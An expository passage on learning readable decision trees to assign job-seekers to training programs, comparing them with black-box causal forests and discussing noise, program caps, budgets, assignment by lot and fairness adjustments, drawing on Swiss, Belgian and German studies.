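Suppose, as an invented example, that the computer course is better than the vocational course by half a month for every person, so targeting cannot help. Suppose the error in the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 1.3 months. A black box would then send 35% of people to the vocational course. Compared with sending everyone to the computer course, this would appear to gain 0.31 months per person but would actually lose 0.18.

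The apparent gain and the share of people moved are close to the Swiss figures of 0.30 months and 37%. A real gain could produce the same figures, so this doesn't prove that the Swiss gain is noise. But the forest was trained on only around 350 participants per course, so errors of this size are plausible.

The tree's estimated value comes from the same forest and could also be too high, though probably by less, because a tree averages the errors within each leaf.

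### The same records with standard errors

Knaus had already studied almost the same job-seekers, in a dataset of 62,530 people with five options. He evaluated his trees with doubly robust scores, so his test does use the actual outcomes of people outside the training data. He learned trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 from two lists of features. The short list had gender, nationality, age, past income and the caseworker's rating of the person's employability. The long list had 16 objective measures of education and work history.

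The table shows how many more months in work the trees achieved than three simple alternatives, with standard errors in brackets.

| Tree | No program for anyone | Vocational course for everyone | Computer course for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1, 5 features | 3.27 (0.41) | 0.05 (0.50) | −0.09 (0.49) |
| Depth 2, 5 features | 3.79 (0.41) | 0.57 (0.42) | 0.43 (0.52) |
| Depth 3, 5 features | 3.92 (0.42) | 0.70 (0.47) | 0.56 (0.48) |
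| Depth 1, 16 features | 3.44 (0.41) | 0.22 (0.51) | 0.08 (0.48) |
| Depth 2, 16 features | 3.63 (0.42) | 0.41 (0.49) | 0.27 (0.50) |
| Depth 3, 16 features | 3.51 (0.43) | 0.28 (0.47) | 0.14 (0.49) |

Every tree is clearly better than no program, but none is significantly better than sending everyone to the computer course or everyone to the vocational course. The largest estimated gain over the computer course is 0.56 months, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 1.5. That interval includes zero, the black box's apparent gain of 0.30, and gains several times larger.

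The sample is large, but the precision of this comparison depends mostly on the 858 people who had taken a vocational course and the 905 who had taken a computer course. Distinguishing a gain of 0.3 months from zero would require a standard error of about 0.15, and therefore roughly ten times as many records. Bearth and colleagues report no standard errors for their policy values, and their test group is less than a fifth of the size of Knaus's sample. The 3% share is therefore a ratio of two gains that cannot be measured with so few records. I trust the finding that two courses are much better than no program, but not the ranking of the tree, the black box and giving everyone the computer course.

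Knaus's results also show that, with 16 features, the more flexible depth-3 tree did slightly worse on held-out people than the depth-2 tree, though the difference is well within the margin of error. His main results do not include a value for a black-box policy.

### Unemployed people in Belgium

The black box's advantage looks smaller in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. *Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2019) studies about 60,000 people aged 21 to 55 who claimed unemployment benefits after losing their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. In the first nine months, 1,305 started short vocational training, 1,220 longer vocational training, and 1,115 orientation training, which helps people choose an occupation. The other 56,324 entered no program.

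A modified causal forest estimates how each program would change the time people spend in work over the next 30 months. On average, short training adds 3.4 months and longer training adds 1, while orientation training subtracts 1.4. The gains are largest for recent immigrants who speak little Dutch.

Cockx and colleagues then simulate different ways of assigning people. The policies aim for more months in employment and fewer in unemployment, with equal weight on each.

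| Assignment | Months employed | Months unemployed | Change in employment for people who switch | Change in unemployment for people who switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 16.1 | 10.9 | – | – |
| Random, same program sizes | 16.1 | 10.9 | +0.9% | −0.1% |
| Black box, unlimited places | 19.4 | 8.9 | +21.9% | −18.5% |
| Best black box, current places | 16.4 | 10.8 | +19.3% | −8.0% |
| Depth-3 tree, current places | 16.3 | 10.8 | +15.0% | −4.2% |
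| Depth-4 tree, current places | 16.4 | 10.8 | +14.6% | −6.7% |

Caseworkers did no better than random assignment with the same number of places, so they were apparently not choosing programs by how much each person would gain. Flanders judged its caseworkers by how many participants found jobs, which rewarded them for picking people who would have found work anyway.

With unlimited places, the black box assigns 97% of people to short vocational training, so there is almost no targeting to do. Cockx and colleagues don't discuss an unrestricted tree because it would do practically the same.

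They also tried to limit the influence of noise by moving people only when the estimated gain was statistically significant. This rule assigned about 60% of people to training instead of 97%, but achieved 82% of the unrestricted policy's gain in employment. Many of the unrestricted policy's additional assignments therefore rested on small or uncertain effects.

Cockx and colleagues report that, when places are limited to current numbers, the depth-3 tree achieves about 70% of the best black box's gain and the depth-4 tree 78%. These figures appear to come from adding the percentage changes in employment and unemployment for people who switch. For the depth-3 tree, (15.0 + 4.2) / (19.3 + 8.0) is 70%. Its share is 78% for employment alone and 52% for unemployment alone.

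These shares are only a rough guide because each policy moves a different set of people. If one policy moves twice as many people as another, the same percentage change means twice the total gain. Averages for the whole population would avoid this problem, but training reaches only 6% of people, so the policies' averages differ by about a tenth of a month at most, and rounding hides most of that difference. Cockx and colleagues also give no standard errors for these averages, and they mention overfitting as a concern with the black box.

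One leaf of the depth-4 tree looks like overfitting. It sends one group to longer vocational training only if they became unemployed in December 2014, the first month in the data. Cockx and colleagues say the reasons for this part of the tree are not intuitively clear. No future job-seeker can meet that condition, so some of the extra gain from the fourth question may not carry over to new people. A black box trained on the same features could contain many patterns like this, and they would be much harder to find.

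The depth-3 tree has no such leaf. It assigns training only to people over 28. Those born in the eastern EU countries get short or long vocational training, depending on how much they have recently worked in Belgium. Those born elsewhere who speak no Dutch get orientation training, and everyone else gets no program.

### Simulations with known outcomes

In a simulation, the analyst knows what would happen to each person under every option, so the test scores contain no estimation error. In their 2022 simulations, Amram, Dunn and Zhuo generated people with ten features and made past treatment depend on people's prospects, as it often does in office records. They trained each method on between 100 and 5,000 people, measured its regret against the ideal assignment on another 60,000, and repeated every experiment 100 times.

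The policy trees used doubly robust scores and could have up to five levels of questions. One of the two black boxes, "regress and compare", fits a separate random forest for each option and chooses the option with the best predicted outcome. The other treats everyone for whom a causal forest estimates a favorable effect.

The table lists the seven experiments with a single treatment. The "baseline" is the part of the outcome that treatment doesn't affect, and "stepwise" means the value jumps at one or more thresholds.

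| Baseline | Effect of treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Stepwise | Tree best, regress and compare much slower to improve |
| Stepwise | Linear in one feature | Tree and causal forest quickly reach zero regret |
| Quadratic | Stepwise | Tree best, causal forest close behind |
| Linear | Linear | Both black boxes improve faster than the tree |
| Constant | Piecewise linear | Regress and compare best |
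| Stepwise | Quadratic | Both black boxes much better, and the tree stops improving |
| Piecewise linear | Piecewise linear | Roughly equal |

The baseline makes little difference to the tree, because it raises or lowers a person's outcomes under both options equally. Regress and compare has to model the baseline separately for each option, and errors in those models can change which option appears better. The simpler rule can therefore do better in the first and third experiments. In the second, the effect changes smoothly, but the best treatment changes only where the effect crosses zero, so the tree needs only one question.

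The tree fell behind when the boundary between people who should and shouldn't be treated was curved or depended on several features at once. More data did not help in the sixth experiment because even the best tree of the permitted size could not follow the boundary. The experiments with three options had the same pattern. Regress and compare did best when one of the effects was quadratic, and the tree did best when both were stepwise.

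These results probably show the trees at their best at predicting good treatments, but not at their most readable. A five-level tree can have 32 leaves, which are hard to fit on a printed card. A tree of depth 2 or 3 would perform worse in the experiments with smooth effects.

Amram, Dunn and Zhuo also apply their trees to real records, but they mostly compare them with other kinds of tree. For diabetes treatment, they add an "oracle" that gives each patient the drug regimen with the best estimated outcome in the test data. The oracle is useful as a ceiling, but nobody could follow it as a policy, and its estimated benefit includes the full exaggeration that comes from picking the best of several noisy estimates.

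### Does a readable rule have to cost anything?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where none exists. Her argument concerns predictive models, especially for data whose features already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of past jobs. Jo and colleagues cite her when explaining why they prefer a rule that is simple from the start to a black box explained afterwards.

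In prediction, an analyst can easily check whether the trade-off exists by counting each model's errors once the outcomes are known, but an office cannot check a policy this directly.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure. *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, the hepatitis C study, uses a tree to predict which group a patient belongs to, and accepts that simpler trees make more classification errors. But an error matters only if it changes the treatment a patient gets.

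The simulations support a limited version of Rudin's claim. A readable tree can match or beat a black box if the best program changes at a few thresholds, or if the data are too noisy for good individual estimates. The claim fails if the best program depends smoothly on many features and the office has enough records to learn the pattern. The sixth experiment shows that a larger sample then makes the tree's disadvantage clearer instead of removing it.

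The evidence from job-seekers is harder to interpret because the tree's loss can look small or large depending on the denominator. In Switzerland, the tree's average of 17.88 months is less than 2% below the black box's 18.17, but the tree loses 97% of the benefit of matching people to programs. The second comparison is the relevant one for an office deciding whether to target at all, since sending everyone to the computer course is even easier to explain than a tree.

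But the black box's advantage in that comparison may be partly or wholly an artifact of how its value was calculated. In Belgium, the apparent loss from using a tree is 20–30%, but the black box's figure is open to similar doubts. I suspect both studies overstate how much is lost by using a readable rule, though nothing in the simulations suggests that the loss is always zero.

An office can tell whether the tree or the black box works better for its own programs only if it has enough past participants in each one. With a few hundred per program, it probably couldn't detect a difference between the two, or between either of them and assigning everyone to the best single program. Without evidence that a more complicated rule helps anyone, I think the office should use the simplest of the three.

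## Assigning people when program places are limited

The highest-scoring rules in the Swiss and Belgian tests would need far more program places than the offices had. To produce a rule that an office can follow, the search has to account for what programs cost or how many places they have.

### Subtracting costs

If the agency can put a value on a month of work, it only needs to convert each program's cost to months and subtract it from that program's scores before the search begins. For example, if it values a month of work at €2,000 and the vocational course costs €3,000 per person, every score for the course falls by 1.5 months. If "no program" costs nothing, a leaf then gets the course only when its people gain more than 1.5 months of work on average.

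Many agencies have a fixed budget and no agreed value for a month of work. Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, shows that the best unrestricted rule still subtracts a cost. With one program, it treats a person if

gain − λ × cost ≥ 0

λ is a shadow price, roughly the gain that another €1,000 of budget would buy. The agency raises λ until the budget just covers everyone who passes the test. Costs can differ between people, for instance because those with weaker skills need longer training. At a λ of 1.2 months per €1,000, someone who gains 3 months from a €2,000 course passes (3 − 2.4 = 0.6), but someone who gains 5 months from a €5,000 course does not (5 − 6 = −1).

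The agency can get nearly the best possible result by ranking people by gain per euro and enrolling them in that order until the money runs out. Finding the exact best group among N people could mean comparing 2^N groups. Ranking leads to wrong choices only near the point where the money runs out, so the loss per person is tiny in a large population.

Some agencies must also reach a minimum number of people. Cerulli's rule then adds the same bonus to everyone's result, which favors people who are cheap to train, since each person counts equally toward the minimum. Ranking by gain per euro leaves out this bonus, so it can lead to poor choices when the minimum is hard to meet and costs differ a lot between people.

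### Capping the number of places

To account for a cap on places during the search, the software can either reject every tree that sends too many people to a program or subtract a penalty from the scores for each scarce place.

The earlier example with eight job-seekers shows why a cap can hurt a tree more than a black box. These are the months each person would gain from the course:

| Months worked in past 24 | Age 30 | Age 55 |
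|---|---|---|
| 3 | +4 | −4 |
| 9 | +3 | +3 |
| 15 | −1 | −1 |
| 21 | −3 | +4 |

Without a cap, the black box assigns the four people with positive gains to training, for a total gain of 14 months. The best depth-2 tree assigns five people to training, for a total gain of 13 months, because one of its leaves includes the 55-year-old with 15 months of work, who loses a month.

Now suppose the course has four places. The black box is unaffected. The tree has one person too many, and it can't drop just the person who loses. The best depth-2 tree within the cap trains the two younger people with the least work and the 55-year-old with the most. It gains 11 months and leaves one place empty, although another 55-year-old would gain 3 months from it. (Keeping the five-person tree and drawing lots for the four places would gain 10.4 months on average.)

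Rejecting trees that use too many places rules out the fast recursion, because the two sides of a split then compete for places. Subtracting a penalty of p months for each place used lets the search solve the two sides separately again. In the example, the five-person tree is then worth 13 − 5p months and the three-person tree 11 − 3p. For any penalty between 1 and 3 months, the search chooses the three-person tree.

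A per-person penalty can also miss the best tree within the cap. For example, a tree that trained four people and gained 11.5 months would beat the three-person tree and stay within the cap, but no penalty would select it. After subtracting the penalty, the five-person tree would score higher than the four-person tree if the penalty were below 1 month, and the three-person tree would score higher if it were 1 month or more.

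The analyst also has to find the right price. The modified causal forest's software, mcf, can do this automatically. According to *Optimal Policy Allocation*, a page of mcf's documentation, it looks for prices at which the black box meets the caps in the training data, then uses them for the tree. In the example, the black box meets the cap at a price of zero, but at that price the search returns the five-person tree, which exceeds the cap. The software lets the analyst multiply the automatic prices when this happens, but multiplying zero has no effect, so the analyst would have to enter a price by hand.

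Caps reduce a tree's performance less when its thresholds can be adjusted finely. Take the diagonal example, in which the program changes a person's outcome by X1 − X2, and suppose there are places for 10% of people. The ideal rule gains 0.070 per person. A depth-1 tree that treats everyone with X1 above 0.9 achieves 64% of that gain, compared with 75% of the ideal gain when places were unlimited. A depth-2 tree that treats people with X1 above 0.68 and X2 below 0.32 achieves 97%, slightly more than the 94% achieved by a depth-2 tree without a cap. Caps cause more difficulty when features have few values or when leaves mix people with very different gains.

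Bodory and colleagues limited offers of coverage to about half the population in the Oregon health insurance data, where age cutoffs allow fine control over how many people get an offer. Their depth-2 tree with this limit offers coverage to people aged 37 to 51 and to older people in metropolitan areas. They estimate that 52.9% of people would have a primary care visit within a year, compared with 51.5% if the places were assigned at random and 55.0% if everyone got the offer. A depth-3 tree reaches 53.5%. Both trees stay within the limit and leave few places empty.

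### Swiss job-seekers in 2014–15

In *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2025) tested capped trees on people aged 25 to 55 who became eligible for Swiss unemployment benefits between January 2014 and June 2015. They analysed 113,329 permanent residents separately from 34,229 temporary residents, who have shorter work records in Switzerland.

The largest program is a temporary wage subsidy, which tops up the income of people who accept a temporary job that pays less than their benefits. The others are basic courses (such as how to apply for jobs), training courses (such as languages or computing) and employment programs, which offer unpaid work outside the regular labor market. The outcome is the number of months in work during the third year after the program starts, which excludes the early lock-in period. The subsidy adds an average of 0.74 months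 of work for permanent residents and 0.98 for temporary residents.

The trees could use seven features: gender, education, origin, past employment, past earnings, the sector of the last job and the local unemployment rate. Each program was capped at the share of people who had actually entered it, and "no program" had no cap. The table shows results for people outside the fitting sample. "Depth 4+3" means a depth-4 tree with a depth-3 tree inside each leaf.

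| Assignment | Permanent: months in work | Permanent: no program | Permanent: wage subsidy | Temporary: months in work | Temporary: no program | Temporary: wage subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 9.04 | 43% | 26% | 7.99 | 40% | 28% |
| Black box, no caps | 9.52 | 0% | 99.7% | 8.59 | 0% | 96% |
| Depth-2 tree, no caps | 9.52 | 0% | 100% | 8.59 | 0% | 100% |
| Black box, capped | 9.15 | 53% | 28% | 8.08 | 39% | 28% |
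| Depth-2 tree, capped | 9.06 | 70% | 24% | 7.92 | 72% | 28% |
| Depth-3 tree, capped | 9.07 | 67% | 23% | 7.95 | 69% | 29% |
| Depth-4 tree, capped | 9.06 | 65% | 22% | 7.92 | 71% | 26% |
| Depth 4+1, capped | 9.06 | 63% | 20% | 7.95 | 66% | 27% |
| Depth 4+2, capped | 9.08 | 62% | 25% | 7.97 | 62% | 28% |
| Depth 4+3, capped | 9.09 | 64% | 21% | 7.96 | 63% | 28% |
| Depth-3 tree, double subsidy places | 9.24 | 49% | 51% | 8.22 | 42% | 58% |
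| Depth-3 tree, triple subsidy places | 9.39 | 23% | 75% | 8.46 | 13% | 83% |

Without caps on program places, the tree matches the black box because both assign practically everyone to the wage subsidy, which an office could do without a tree.

When program places are capped, the black box gains 0.11 months over the caseworkers for permanent residents, and the depth-3 tree gains 0.03, which is less than a day. For temporary residents, the black box gains 0.09 months, while the depth-3 tree does slightly worse than the caseworkers. Mascolo and colleagues report no standard errors for these averages. Judging by how much outcomes vary in their data, even a plain average over a test group of this size would have a standard error of about 0.03 months for permanent residents and 0.07 for temporary residents, so the differences between the capped trees and the caseworkers are too small to trust.

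The capped depth-3 trees leave more than two thirds of people without a program, while the caseworkers left about 40% without one. This does little harm to permanent residents, since basic courses lower their employment in the third year and training courses have no average effect. But all four programs help temporary residents on average, and the tree leaves nearly all of their places in basic courses, training courses and employment programs empty. Filling those places at random would add about 0.14 months, assuming each program's average effect, and bring the tree to roughly 8.1 months, about level with the capped black box. So the tree's shortfall seems to come mostly from unused places.

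The way the software sets the threshold for assigning people to a course probably explains the empty places. Suppose the gain from a course averages 0.5 months, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across people, and the course has room for 15% of them. The black box fills the course with a threshold of 0.81 months. A leaf gets the course only if its average gain is above that threshold, and if the tree's features explain little of the variation, there may be no such leaf. If the analyst lowers the threshold below 0.5, many leaves can qualify at once and exceed the course's capacity.

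Making the tree deeper barely helped. The 4+3 tree can have 128 leaves, yet it gains only 0.05 months of employment over the caseworkers for permanent residents and does worse than them for temporary residents. Adding subsidy places helped far more. For permanent residents, doubling the places raised the gain over the caseworkers to 0.20 months, almost twice that of the capped black box, and tripling them raised it to 0.35 months. With twice the places, the tree assigns no one in either group to the other programs.

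Mascolo and colleagues therefore recommend expanding the subsidy gradually, with checks that subsidized firms don't gain an unfair advantage. Caution makes sense because the estimates assume no spillovers. The researchers defend this assumption because the programs are small relative to the labor market, which would be less true if the subsidy covered most job-seekers. Each participant also needs a temporary job, and an office can't create those by changing its assignment rule.

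### Long-term unemployed people in Germany

*Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed* (Goller, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) studied 302,626 unemployed welfare recipients aged 25 to 54. Three programs started in early 2010: job training, which taught people to choose and apply for jobs; a program to reduce personal obstacles to work; and placement services run by private firms. The outcome is days in regular employment over the next 36 months.

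The analysis excludes a fourth program, internships in firms, because it failed a check for hidden confounding. Men who entered an internship in 2010 had worked about 15 more days in a year around 2008 than comparable men who did not. The internship can't have caused that earlier difference, so the firms were probably choosing people based on traits missing from the records. The other three programs passed the check.

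Goller and colleagues simulated different ways of assigning 10,000 people to programs. There were places for 7.2% of them in job training, 5.1% in the program on obstacles and 4.0% in placement services.

| Assignment | Average days in work | Gain over caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 171.3 | – |
| Random, same number of places | 171.3 | 0.0 |
| Black box, no caps | 222.4 | 51.1 |
| Depth-4 tree, no caps | 217.9 | 46.6 |
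| Best black box, each program capped | 178.2 | 6.9 |
| Longest out of work first, each program capped | 172.0 | 0.8 |
| Depth-3 tree, each program capped | 174.0 | 2.8 |
| Depth-4 tree, each program capped | 174.4 | 3.2 |
| Depth-4 tree, only total places capped | 177.1 | 5.8 |

The depth-4 tree achieves 91% of the black box's gain without caps but only 46% with them. The black box's figures are probably too high in both cases, because it is judged by its own scores. Still, the example with eight job-seekers would lead one to expect this drop. With caps, the search has to find leaves whose people gain from their assigned program and are few enough to fit in it.

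The last row replaces the three caps with one limit on the total number of places. This nearly doubles the tree's gain, but the tree then assigns 15.7% of people to placement services, four times the actual share. Whether an office could afford this depends on each program's cost, and Goller and colleagues had no cost data. An agency that can move money between programs should at least test this version before accepting a separate cap for each.

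The depth-4 tree with separate caps uses five features: earnings in the past year, length of the last job, type of the last job, gender and type of regional labor market. It first splits people by whether they earned at least €1,044 in the past year. Men below that amount get no program, while the assignment of women below it depends on their occupation and region. Placement services are the most effective program for men on average, but the tree assigns no men to them because places are few and women gain more.

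The tree also strongly favors people in West Germany and in regions with good labor markets. Women there gain more from the programs, so the assignments raise total employment, but Goller and colleagues warn that they could widen the gap between East and West. Their depth-3 tree uses education and days worked in the past five years instead of region and earnings, and yields only about 0.4 fewer days of work per person. That seems a small loss for an agency worried about regional inequality.

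### Why a tree can exceed its caps on new people

The search enforces a cap only on the people in the fitting sample. Suppose a tree sends exactly 25% of the population to a course that has 250 places for every 1,000 job-seekers. The number it sends will vary by about 14 people from one group of 1,000 to the next, and it will exceed 250 about half the time. The search also makes overruns more likely because it tends to select trees that barely meet the cap in the sample, including some that meet it by luck.

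Mascolo and colleagues note that their programs sometimes exceed the actual shares for this reason. Chance can explain small overruns, such as when the depth-3 tree sends 29.2% of temporary residents to the wage subsidy, against a cap of about 28%. But the capped black box sends 11.0% of permanent residents to training courses, when only 6.4% had taken one. That gap is too large to be chance, which would typically move the share by about 0.2 percentage points with a test group of about 17,000.

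The black box assigns 28.0% of permanent residents to wage subsidies, 11.0% to training courses and 6.0% to employment programs. These shares almost exactly match the actual shares for temporary residents, so the analysis may have applied the temporary residents' caps to permanent residents. If so, the capped results for permanent residents are somewhat too favorable.

Before adopting a tree, an office can check what share of held-out people the tree assigns to each program, and raise the price of a place in any program that would be too full. It can also fit the tree with a cap below the real one. In the example with 250 places, a tree that sends 22.8% of people to the course would exceed the limit in only about one group in 20, but would leave about 22 places empty on average. If the mix of job-seekers changes during the year, the office will have to adjust the thresholds again.

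A budget is harder to keep to than a limit on places, because an agency often doesn't know in advance what each person will cost. Some eligible people never enroll, and others need more help than expected. Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, proves that requiring the estimated cost to fit the budget can fail even in large samples. No method can guarantee, for every plausible population, both that spending stays within the budget and that the benefit is at least as high as under any affordable rule.

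Sun therefore offers two methods: a cautious one that finds the best rule that is very likely to stay within the budget, and one that allows overspending when the extra benefit is worth more than the extra cost. Sun applied both to the Oregon data, letting the income limit for public insurance vary with the number of children and setting the budget at its current level. The cautious method produced lower income limits than the current ones, because costs varied so much between households that staying within the budget was hard to ensure. The other method raised the limits for many households, especially those with children. An employment office would need the cautious method for a classroom with a fixed number of seats, but might prefer the other for a wage subsidy if it can ask for more money during the year.

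## Probabilistic splits and when a tree should assign by lot

A tree can assign a stated share of the people in a leaf to a program by random draw and leave the rest without one. Random assignment cannot raise the policy value by itself, but it can help when a limit on places or a fairness requirement rules out the assignments that would otherwise be best.

### Why a lot needs a constraint

Let π_d(x) be the probability that a policy gives program d to a person with features x. The policy value is then

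V(π) = E[Σ π_d(X) × μ_d(X)]

where the sum runs over the programs and μ_d(X) is the average outcome in program d for people with features X. The value is linear in the probabilities. Suppose the people in a leaf would work 10 months on average with no program and 12 with the course. If a share p of them take the course, the average is 10 + 2p, which is highest when p is 1.

The result of a lot is always a weighted average of the programs' results, so it can't exceed the best of them. An office can replace every lot with the leaf's best program and lose nothing. The same argument covers a lot that chooses between whole trees. Without constraints, then, some rule without lots is always among the best, as *Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule* (2025) also notes in a study of HIV care. (The averaged rules of Barnhard and colleagues do use lots without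 a constraint, but their purpose is to make the value vary less from sample to sample.)

Assigning by lot can raise the total gain when places are capped. Suppose a course has 100 places, the 60 people in one leaf would gain 3 months each, and the 80 in another would gain 2. Without lots, the office can train only one of the leaves, for a total gain of at most 180 months. If it trains the first leaf and fills the other 40 places by lot from the second, the total is 260 months.

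*Individualized treatment rules under stochastic treatment cost constraints* (2022) describes assignment under a budget as a fractional knapsack problem. The office funds the most valuable groups first and, if the budget can't cover all of the last group, chooses among its members by lot. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) proves that the best rule within a budget needs lots only for people exactly at the cutoff. Lots are therefore much more useful in a tree, where everyone in a leaf is tied, than in a black box that uses finely measured features, where hardly anyone is exactly at the cutoff.

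Probabilistic splits also help in the example with eight job-seekers and four places, where the best depth-2 tree within the cap gained 11 months and left a place empty. That tree leaves out the two 55-year-olds who had worked 9 and 15 months, though the best tree without a cap assigns both to training. If the office draws lots between them for the fourth place, the gain rises to 12 months on average.

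*Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) describes a lottery that meets the cap "in expectation". If each of the 80 people in the second leaf has an independent 50% chance of a place, the number who get one will typically differ from 40 by four or five. When the number of seats is fixed, drawing exactly 40 names avoids this.

### Probabilistic splits and soft trees

In the notation of Cussens and colleagues, an ordinary split sends everyone at or below the threshold left and everyone else right. A probabilistic split differs only for people exactly at the threshold, sending a stated share of them to each side by random draw.

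"Soft" trees also involve probabilities, but they apply them to everybody. A person with feature value x might go right with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − c)/τ))

where c is the threshold and τ sets how gradual the change is. With a threshold of 12 months and a τ of 2, someone who worked 12 months goes right with a probability of 50%, someone who worked 14 months with 73%, and someone who worked 18 months with 95%.

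Probabilistic splits are meant to make training easier. In an ordinary tree, a tiny change in a threshold usually reassigns nobody, so the gradient of the tree's value is zero and gradient-based methods can't improve the threshold. When the split probabilities change smoothly with the threshold, the tree's value does too, so these methods can be used.

The randomness does not raise the value. Sending people right with these probabilities is the same as drawing a random threshold near 12 months and applying it strictly. The soft tree's value is therefore an average of the values of ordinary trees with different thresholds, so at least one of those trees does at least as well. An analyst who trains a soft tree can then look for that ordinary tree. A probabilistic split, by contrast, is meant to stay in the rule that the office uses.

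### Ranking people within their own group

Bearth and colleagues use probabilistic splits to meet a fairness requirement. Their sensitive attributes are gender and nationality, which divide job-seekers in Switzerland into four groups: Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women. The Swiss authorities explicitly promote equal opportunities on both, and Austria quickly ended a pilot of a similar algorithm after public criticism on the same grounds.

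They require action fairness, which means that the assigned program is statistically independent of the sensitive attributes. If 20% of Swiss men go to the vocational course, 20% of foreign women must go there too. They take the definition from *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2024).

Hiding gender and nationality from the tree is not enough, because past earnings and degrees can stand in for them. The method of Bearth and colleagues removes these differences feature by feature:

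1. Estimate the scores from all features, including gender and nationality.
2. Replace each feature the tree may use with the person's rank within their own group, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. People with the same value get random ranks within the range they share.
3. Search for the best tree on these ranks with the usual software.
4. Translate each rank threshold back into the original units, separately for each group.
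5. If several people in a group have exactly the threshold value, split them by lot in the proportion that their ranks imply.

Splitting on whether a person's earnings are in the top half of their own group sends half of each group to each side. But a rank means little to a job-seeker or a caseworker, which is why the fourth step is needed.

In their example, the search chooses a rank threshold of 0.33. In one group, the two people nearest this threshold have ranks of 0.32 and 0.35 and feature values of 1.5 and 3. The rank of 0.33 lies a third of the way between their ranks, so the threshold in original units is 2. Suppose ten people in this group reach the split with a value of exactly 2, and eight of them have random ranks below 0.33. The translated rule sends everyone below 2 and 80% of those at 2 to the left, and everyone else to the right.

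With a yes/no feature, most of a group can fall exactly at the threshold. In an invented example, 70% of Swiss men and 40% of foreign women have a degree, and the tree splits at a rank of 0.5.

| | Without a degree | With a degree | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss men who go left | 100% | 29% | 50% |
| Foreign women who go left | 83% | 0% | 50% |

Half of each group goes left, as intended, but all the Swiss men with a degree and all the foreign women without one are sent left or right by lot. Without the lot, no threshold on a yes/no feature could equalize the shares.

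Bearth and colleagues also try adjusting the scores, either instead of the features or along with them. They give each score the same distribution in all four groups while keeping everyone's rank within their group. If they adjust only the scores, the tree can still split on the original features and doesn't need to assign anyone by lot.

### What happened to the Swiss job-seekers

They measure unfairness by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association between program and group) to 1 (perfect association):

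V = √(χ² / (N × (C − 1)))

χ² is the usual test statistic for independence, N is the number of people, and C is the number of programs or groups, whichever is smaller. All their trees use only the vocational and computer courses. In that case V can be converted into percentage points, because it equals the typical gap between a group's share in the vocational course and the overall share s, divided by √(s(1 − s)). The last column of the table makes this conversion. The outcome is again months in work over the whole 31-month period.

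| Depth-3 tree | Months in work | Share in vocational course | Cramér's V | Typical gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits on gender and nationality | 17.909 | 20.1% | 0.459 | 18.4 |
| Leaves them out | 17.882 | 11.5% | 0.266 | 8.5 |
| Scores adjusted | 17.880 | 14.5% | 0.248 | 8.7 |
| Features adjusted, not translated back | 17.883 | 12.4% | 0.089 | 2.9 |
| Features adjusted, readable | 17.884 | 13.0% | 0.087 | 2.9 |
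| Features and scores adjusted, readable | 17.882 | 19.2% | 0.077 | 3.0 |

Adjusting the features reduces V from 0.266 to 0.087 and leaves the value at 17.88 months. Adjusting the scores alone does little to reduce V, because the tree's assignments still depend on the original features. Bearth and colleagues prefer the tree in the last row, which has the lowest V, but its gap in percentage points is no smaller than that of the tree above it. It sends more people to the vocational course, which lowers V for the same gap.

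Tests still clearly reject independence for both readable trees. The caseworkers' assignments had a V of 0.065, which looks better, but the caseworkers used all six options, so the formula divides by three instead of one. On the trees' scale, their V would be about 0.11, a little worse than the adjusted trees' V.

The unchanged value is weak evidence that a tree can be made fair with little loss in value. The unadjusted tree barely beat sending everyone to the computer course, so there was almost no gain for the fairness adjustment to reduce. Sending everyone to the computer course also has a V of exactly zero, so an office that cared about both fairness and the 31-month average would have little reason to use a tree.

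The later periods are a better test, because targeting gains more there.

| Tree | Months 13–24: months in work | Months 13–24: V (p-value) | Months 20–31: months in work | Months 20–31: V (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out gender and nationality | 7.782 | 0.379 (0.000) | 7.872 | 0.354 (0.000) |
| Features adjusted, not translated back | 7.776 | 0.017 (0.313) | 7.863 | 0.008 (0.857) |
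| Features adjusted, readable | 7.778 | 0.024 (0.083) | 7.860 | 0.028 (0.028) |
| Features and scores adjusted, readable | 7.776 | 0.016 (0.409) | 7.860 | 0.029 (0.018) |

Here the adjustment reduces the tree's targeting gain by roughly a tenth and removes nearly all of the association. In both periods, leaving out gender and nationality had made the assignments less fair than letting the tree split on them. For months 20–31, V was 0.354 without them and 0.252 with them. The other features apparently acted as proxies for gender and nationality, and the tree relied on them more when it could not use those two attributes directly.

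For the final year, translating the tree back into the original units raises V from 0.008 to 0.028, and the test rejects independence at the 5% level for both readable trees. Bearth and colleagues write that independence can no longer be rejected for the later outcomes, which is true of the second year but not of these two trees. They suggest that the randomness of the splits may reduce fairness.

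Another explanation seems at least as likely. The untranslated tree needs a rank for every new person, and in the test those ranks came from the test group, so each feature had the same distribution in all four groups. The thresholds of the readable trees came from the earlier sample and fit the test group less exactly. In the 31-month results, translating the tree back did not raise V.

The violation is also small. A V of 0.028 corresponds to a typical gap of 1.4 percentage points, and with 11,860 people in the test group, the test rejects independence whenever V is above about 0.026. Bearth and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit dependence and independence. For these two trees it favors independence by several hundred to one.

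An average can stay the same even when individual results change a lot. Bearth and colleagues compared each person's score under their preferred tree with the score under the tree that simply leaves out gender and nationality. They then used an algorithm to group people by the size of the change.

| Group | People | Average change in months | Women | Swiss | Past earnings (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
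| Strong loss | 185 | −2.16 | 54% | 79% | 25,671 |
| Moderate loss | 392 | −1.00 | 58% | 59% | 27,756 |
| No change | 10,688 | 0.00 | 43% | 64% | 43,965 |
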